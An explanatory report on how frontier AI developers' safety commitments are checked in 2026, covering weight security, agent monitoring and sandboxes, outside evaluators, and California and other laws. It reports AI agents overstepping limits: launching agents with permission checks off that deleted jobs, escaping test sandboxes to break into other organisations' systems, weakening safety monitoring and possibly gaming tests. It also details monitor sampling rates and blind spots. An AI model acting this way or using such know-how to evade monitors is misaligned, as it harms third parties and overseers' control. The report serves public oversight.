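Anthropic described the revision as minor and disclosed it in the policy's changelog. But the change came in the same month that the company first released a model under ASL-3 safeguards, just before the standard applied to a product for the first time.

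Anthropic may have examined its defences closely, concluded that no company could reliably stop a skilled insider, and chosen to admit it. Or it may have found that it would miss its own standard and lowered the standard. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. Outsiders could not test the company's controls against either wording, so the public record can't show how much each explanation contributed.

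The May wording changed what would count as falling short of the standard, though the security controls could stay the same. If such an employee had found an easy way to take the weights, that would have been evidence of a failure under the March wording but outside the standard's scope under the May wording.

The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic now promises to maintain still do not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by government attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. In the August report, the company says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. If that is true, Anthropic could not have kept a promise to stop them.

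The models have become more attractive to steal. Anthropic judged that Mythos, a family of models with strong hacking abilities, was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also has an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A standard written to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies protects these models less adequately than it protected the models of 2025, even if nobody has weakened it.

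### Monitoring agents inside the company

AI companies now do much of their work through agents, which are models that use software tools instead of only answering questions. Agents can edit code, start experiments and launch more agents. Anthropic's main check on them happens after they act, when two AI monitors read records of what they wrote and did. One monitor sees only the agent's output, including its written reasoning, while the other also sees the prompt.

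How much they read depends on the type of traffic. The August report gives these rates, for a period ending on 15 July 2026:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Potentially consequential tool use, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
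| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an additional sample | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor that has access to prompts also checks anything the output-only monitor flags. Another stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) a week and escalate any that worry them.

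The low sampling rates are less alarming for repeated misbehaviour than for a single act. At 0.2%, one harmful step has a 1 in 500 chance of entering the sample. If an agent took 500 such steps and the sampling were random, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Part of Anthropic's case for low risk relies on this kind of reasoning. As thezvi paraphrases it, a model would have to think about a catastrophic plan so often that monitors would catch it at least once. This is sensible for a long campaign but offers little reassurance about one destructive command.

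A sampled step may still never reach a person. According to thezvi's account of Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. People read only 50 trajectories a week, so Anthropic has to discard a great deal at some stage.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to disable it. The company says its models did not identify these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. It kept the details out of the public report so that future models would not learn them in training. A researcher from METR (2026) tested the monitors from inside the company and defeated some with modest effort, though METR thinks this would be very hard for current models. *Review of the "Misalignment in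 high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, so it did not independently confirm the rates.

In one incident, Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. No monitoring was in place, so the deletion was discovered because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but because of the logging gap it has no record to confirm this.

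Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely block the same shortcut. By the end of August, it had also extended monitoring to most other forms of agent use with its leading models. These improvements make the published rates somewhat out of date.

Monitoring can also get worse without any change to its coverage. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is candid. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards a model for good results on tasks. If the grader can also see the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic tries to keep reasoning out of grading, but it discovered that a fault in its training software had accidentally let reasoning into the grading of 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. According to thezvi, the company thinks this substantially reduced how well monitors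 could read Mythos Preview's intentions.

### Sandboxes and automatic pauses

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach. The agent's commands run inside it, and only permitted results come out. Whoever configures the sandbox decides whether it has internet access, so a wrong setting can undo the control.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were running without their usual hacking safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. Anthropic found the incidents only in July 2026, about three months after the earliest one, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review old tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to the office of Rep. Casar,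 which has questioned the company about the incidents.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a much stronger safeguard than reviewing a sample of transcripts later, because nobody has to make a decision before the system responds.

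OpenAI has moved in the same direction with new monitoring that checks every token a model produces, using classifiers that read the model's internal activity. It is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the work automatically, according to Fortune (2026). A lot can happen in 30 minutes, so this limits damage more than it prevents it.

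Constantin reports that OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at or above the level of Sol, one of its recent models, despite an overhead of roughly 20%. Since 7 August 2026, the monitoring has also covered all use of Astra with tools. The overhead may fall, since Anthropic's misuse filters once had a similar overhead that later engineering greatly reduced.

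OpenAI had no such monitoring on the model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule still depends on someone judging whether a model's capabilities are at Sol's level. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A control that employees would need permission to change should therefore be at least as hard for their agents to change.

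### Safeguards inside the model

Filters, locks and monitors work only where the developer controls the computers, while a safeguard in the model itself goes wherever the weights go. For example, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model learns less about the subject. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published work on this approach in August 2025.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled its failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The removal reversed a small part of the gain between generations, probably because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes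 it good at ordinary programming.

Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with suitable computers can now run the model without a filter and without leaving a record that Moonshot can see. They can also train it further on the material that Moonshot left out. Restoring missing knowledge should take more work than removing the model's refusals, because the user has to collect the material first. However, much writing about hacking is freely available.

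Open release also changes who can weaken the safeguard. Moonshot cannot loosen it in copies people have already downloaded, whereas a company can quietly loosen a filter on its own servers. It also cannot strengthen those copies, withdraw them or cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. If a tester later finds that the model is more harmful than Moonshot believed, the company can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

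## Commitments checked by outsiders

When a company describes its own filters, locks and monitors, the public can only believe it or not. An outside reviewer can do better, but how much better depends on whether the reviewer has:

- access to the systems, records and people that would reveal a problem
- a standard definite enough that two reviewers would usually agree on whether the company met it
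- independence, so that reporting bad news doesn't cost the reviewer income or friends
- the right to publish findings the company dislikes
- a consequence for the company if it fails

A restaurant inspector usually works for the city, can enter the kitchen, checks it against a list of rules, posts the result, and can have the restaurant closed. Over the past year, reviewers of frontier AI have gained a lot of access and some freedom to publish. They still have no agreed standard, and a bad finding usually has no consequence for the company except bad publicity.

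### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted argument, a draft critique by an Anthropic team, and some internal test evidence. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

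METR also compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found that the redactions were fairly small, that Anthropic had marked them all, and that they mostly hid technical details competitors could use. A reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main remaining disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it out where a tester would see it. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was very low.

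Reviews can be quick. METR received a version of the Opus 4.6 report on 3 March 2026 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) nine days later. Its review of Anthropic's separate argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research took from early March until 8 May and found more serious problems.

That argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Its crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while putting the chance at 40%, which would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

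Five participants initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, but the public report did not reveal this. METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

METR also disputed the logic. If AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while humans still chose the research direction, research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously.

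METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Because some of this evidence came from public use, METR's agreement came only after the model had been released.

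Anthropic had the right to veto both that review and the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which covered the misalignment section of the August risk report. It didn't veto either review or redact anything in them. Even an unused veto could matter, because a reviewer who knows about it may write more gently. During the spring review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it had never appeared.

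### A disagreement the public can't settle

By November 2026, METR was working under better terms and had a more important disagreement with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

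A related dispute was over how Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research. The public version of the company's August report said AI was speeding up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

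The public wording matched the company's best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was about it. METR could point this out because it had read both versions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limits how well readers can check METR's reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

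That is a respectable reason for the redactions, especially for a company worried about the pace of AI progress. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has an assessment from people with less at stake than the company, but not enough evidence to make its own.

### What the other developers have allowed

In the widest exercise so far, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together between 16 February and 16 March 2026 to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about how it monitored them.

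METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security measures. None of the four companies had the right to approve the industry-wide report before publication.

METR disclosed several weaknesses in this arrangement. Any company could silently withdraw before approving the use of its information, so a fifth company could have taken part and dropped out without readers knowing. Companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with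 them.

Outside this pilot, the number of METR partnership evaluations varies widely by company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine that included OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Five included Anthropic's models, and none covered a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

In October 2026, OpenAI also let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring. The two found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. METR has also briefly investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face.

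In its technical report on Gemini 1.5, Google described giving other outside groups several weeks to test an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. They could turn the safety filters down or off, but had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read answers but not see inside the model. xAI has given METR free access to its models, but it wasn't in the four-company pilot, and METR doesn't name it among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments.

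Much of this work tests models rather than whether companies keep their commitments. An outsider might show that a model can help an amateur hacker without learning whether the developer ran the tests its framework requires. Finding that out requires looking at how the company makes its decisions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he committed Anthropic to starting without waiting for its rivals (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

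Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report what they find.

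METR's team followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto their findings. METR may disclose that a redaction happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information.

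Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Working inside a company helps outside evaluators mainly by letting them find problems that nobody there has thought to write down. A reviewer who saw only Anthropic's written arguments would have had no reason to suspect the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, but one who could look at the settings and question engineers would have had a chance of noticing it.

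Extra access also creates security risk. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed the organisation's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It is presumably a more attractive target now that its staff can see inside Anthropic.

Giving evaluators access does not settle what they should measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks much of the talk about audits is ahead of the science. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game those tests.

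This problem affects some promises much more than others. An embedded evaluator could check the access log for model weights against the rule that two people must approve each request, and would probably get a clear answer. Anthropic's promise to delay certain models until it has a strong safety argument is harder to check, because two honest evaluators could read the same argument and disagree about whether it was strong.

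### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, between the two Anthropic announcements, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a short voluntary agreement. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign this one.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

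1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure that its models don't break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
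4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The structure is sensible, and the auditor could take complaints to a board committee that outranks the people running the controls. But the auditor would be checking controls that the company designed, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

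The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but had not named any members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

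A pledge to be audited rests on norms until an auditor is at work. If one of the six companies never appointed an auditor, no technical system would prevent this, no agency could fine the company under the accord, and there would be no auditor to report the breach. The other signatories might complain, and journalists might ask questions.

Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators began the same way. Once METR's team had started, its six members would notice if Anthropic cut their access, and the company would find it hard to remove them quietly. A month before the team arrived, Gyges objected that any authority METR has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it, which is still true. This also weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. A legal duty would be harder to escape, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

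The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Access | Standard | Independence | Publication | If the finding is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring 2026 review of automated research risk | Private documents and answers to questions | Whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims | No payment, but free use of models | Anthropic could veto | Publicity, pressure to correct the report |
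| Four-company pilot | Internal models, raw reasoning, private information | METR's own judgement of the danger | No payment, but free use of models | No veto; companies could redact or leave silently | Publicity |
| METR inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | None settled | No payment, but free use of models | No veto; Anthropic can redact | Publicity |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's, with details unsettled | None settled | Anthropic pays, and Accenture is a large customer | No settled rules | No settled rules |
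| White House Accord | Left to each company | Whether the company's own controls work | Auditor should be independent | Reports go to a board committee | Board committee should see that problems get fixed |

### When the company pays its reviewer

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, though it says that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would have a business relationship to protect even without the evaluation fees.

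In its October announcement, Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not appear to fully meet that test. It is big enough to survive losing a client, but the people doing the evaluations may still worry about being responsible for the loss.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. Donors fund most of its work, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need Anthropic's money. But it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering.

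Gyges argues that METR isn't independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also says METR has too few staff for the job.

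I expect six people could check access logs, but not follow every important training decision at a company of Anthropic's size. METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, which is evidence of METR's independence. But it also admitted that relationships affected what it wrote in the pilot.

The best evidence on whether an auditor's pay changes what they report comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

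Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to see whether the auditors had told the truth. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

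Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

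The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pay alone. It is still strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they audit may report what those companies want to hear, and that a different arrangement can largely fix this.

Evaluating AI is harder than auditing the Gujarat plants, in ways that changing how evaluators are paid would not solve. The Gujarat auditors had a numerical limit and an instrument to measure against it, and the regulator could close a plant, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would act against its developer.

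Some of the Gujarat design would carry over, though. A second team could repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests, as the technicians did with the pollution readings. An industry fund could pay the evaluators, and someone other than the developer could assign them. Random assignment would need a pool of qualified organisations, which is roughly what the money from Anthropic and Accenture is meant to help build.

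## Commitments backed by law or by a company's legal structure

Laws on frontier AI require each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. They mostly set no limit like the one on a plant's soot emissions, which let the Gujarat regulator act on an honest audit.

### How SB 53 makes a company's policy binding

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework on catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve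 a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The framework has to address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of weights and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, including the use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set a minimum number of assessments or a maximum acceptable level of risk.

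The law is strongest when a company has made a specific promise. If a company promises in its framework to run a hacking test before every release and then skips one, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If it promises tests only "where appropriate", the attorney general must first show that the skipped test was appropriate.

The company can also change the promise, subject to the 30-day publication rule, and must review its framework at least once a year. The law does not forbid weakening the promise or set a standard for justifying a change. Zhu found that unannounced changes did not become rarer after the law took effect.

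Developers also have to produce other documents, some of which the public never sees:

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services, confidentially |
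| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The same office, confidentially |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

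SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the framework duty covers. That is unlikely to deter a company from a valuable release, though the legal costs and publicity of a case might.

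Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers reduced the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took internal risk assessments out of public view, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm.

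OpenAI (2025) asked California in August of that year to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law lets California accept an equivalent federal standard only in place of its own incident-reporting rules, so developers must still follow their published frameworks.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The narrower definition of an incident mattered within a year. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident even though, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

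SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires mass casualties or enormous damage. The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without meeting any of these definitions.

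OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not an attack on the developer's own systems, though OpenAI also called for stronger protections against models getting around internal controls.

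### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

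Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could spot a skipped test that a regulator would otherwise hear about only from the company, an employee or a watchdog. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law has been enforced yet.

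The EU AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one way to show that they do. Zhu notes that signatories must maintain a safety framework and give each update to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act.

The Code is more demanding than SB 53 about incident reporting and outside review. Its safety chapter gives signatories two to fifteen days to first report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and a serious cyberattack can qualify even if nobody is hurt. Signatories generally must use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Act allows the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover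 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, which could be hard to treat as a routine expense.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, this was OpenAI's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but treated it as High as a precaution.

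The release came with safeguards that included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced abilities, according to OpenAI's list, quoted in Fortune (2026). The dispute was about the additional safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. They are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides what it can do or sabotages safety research.

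The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if High hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the new model's system card.

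OpenAI also said, based on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the rule was unclear.

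OpenAI may have intended its reading of the rule all along, but it also wrote the rule, decided what the ambiguous part meant, chose the tests and judged the results. A court could have examined each step, but the case doesn't appear to have reached one. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding or fine seems to have followed.

The argument resumed in July. The models that hacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked independently for days, which looks a lot like long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The question was fair, but the hack cannot settle the February dispute, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, while OpenAI's defence was about GPT-5.3-Codex's capabilities.

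### Which document binds the company

In February, Nolan, a reporter, described the promises in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding under California law. OpenAI then published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and by July Nolan was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment.

SB 53 does not specify what happens when a company has two documents that could count as its framework. It defines a framework broadly, as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit that definition, so the attorney general could argue that they are legally binding too. The companies could answer that the law requires each of them to publish one framework, and that they have clearly labelled it. Their answer seems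 somewhat stronger, because penalising companies for breaking any voluntary promise would discourage them from promising more than the law requires.

Even if the companies are right, they can't freely misdescribe their voluntary policies. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to have kept a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though the ban might not apply if it broke the promise and admitted it.

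The Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic's legal document, closely follows the wording of California's statute. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, a promise Zhu describes as nearly a copy of the statutory language. A company that copies the statute takes on little extra legal risk, but readers learn little about what it would do beyond the minimum.

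OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was more specific, and in September it led to a second accusation. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four dangers: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model a tier from one to three for each danger, with different safeguards for each tier. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

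OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework and published the results, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices meet the regulations. This argument may hold for hacking, since OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. It is less convincing for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project.

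OpenAI might have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it skipped the assessment but raise another problem, because SB 53 requires a summary of each assessment under the framework, and its results, by the time of release. This accusation is easier to check than the one from February, because anyone can look for four ratings in a system card, while judging autonomy takes contested tests. If the attorney general proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

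### California turns to older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

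The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or interferes with the community at large. The state can bring a nuisance claim whether or not a company has published a safety framework.

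But OpenAI's promises matter to the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the state can prove this, OpenAI's voluntary assurance could help show that it misled people. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it provided little in response to the subpoenas beyond public information and redacted messages.

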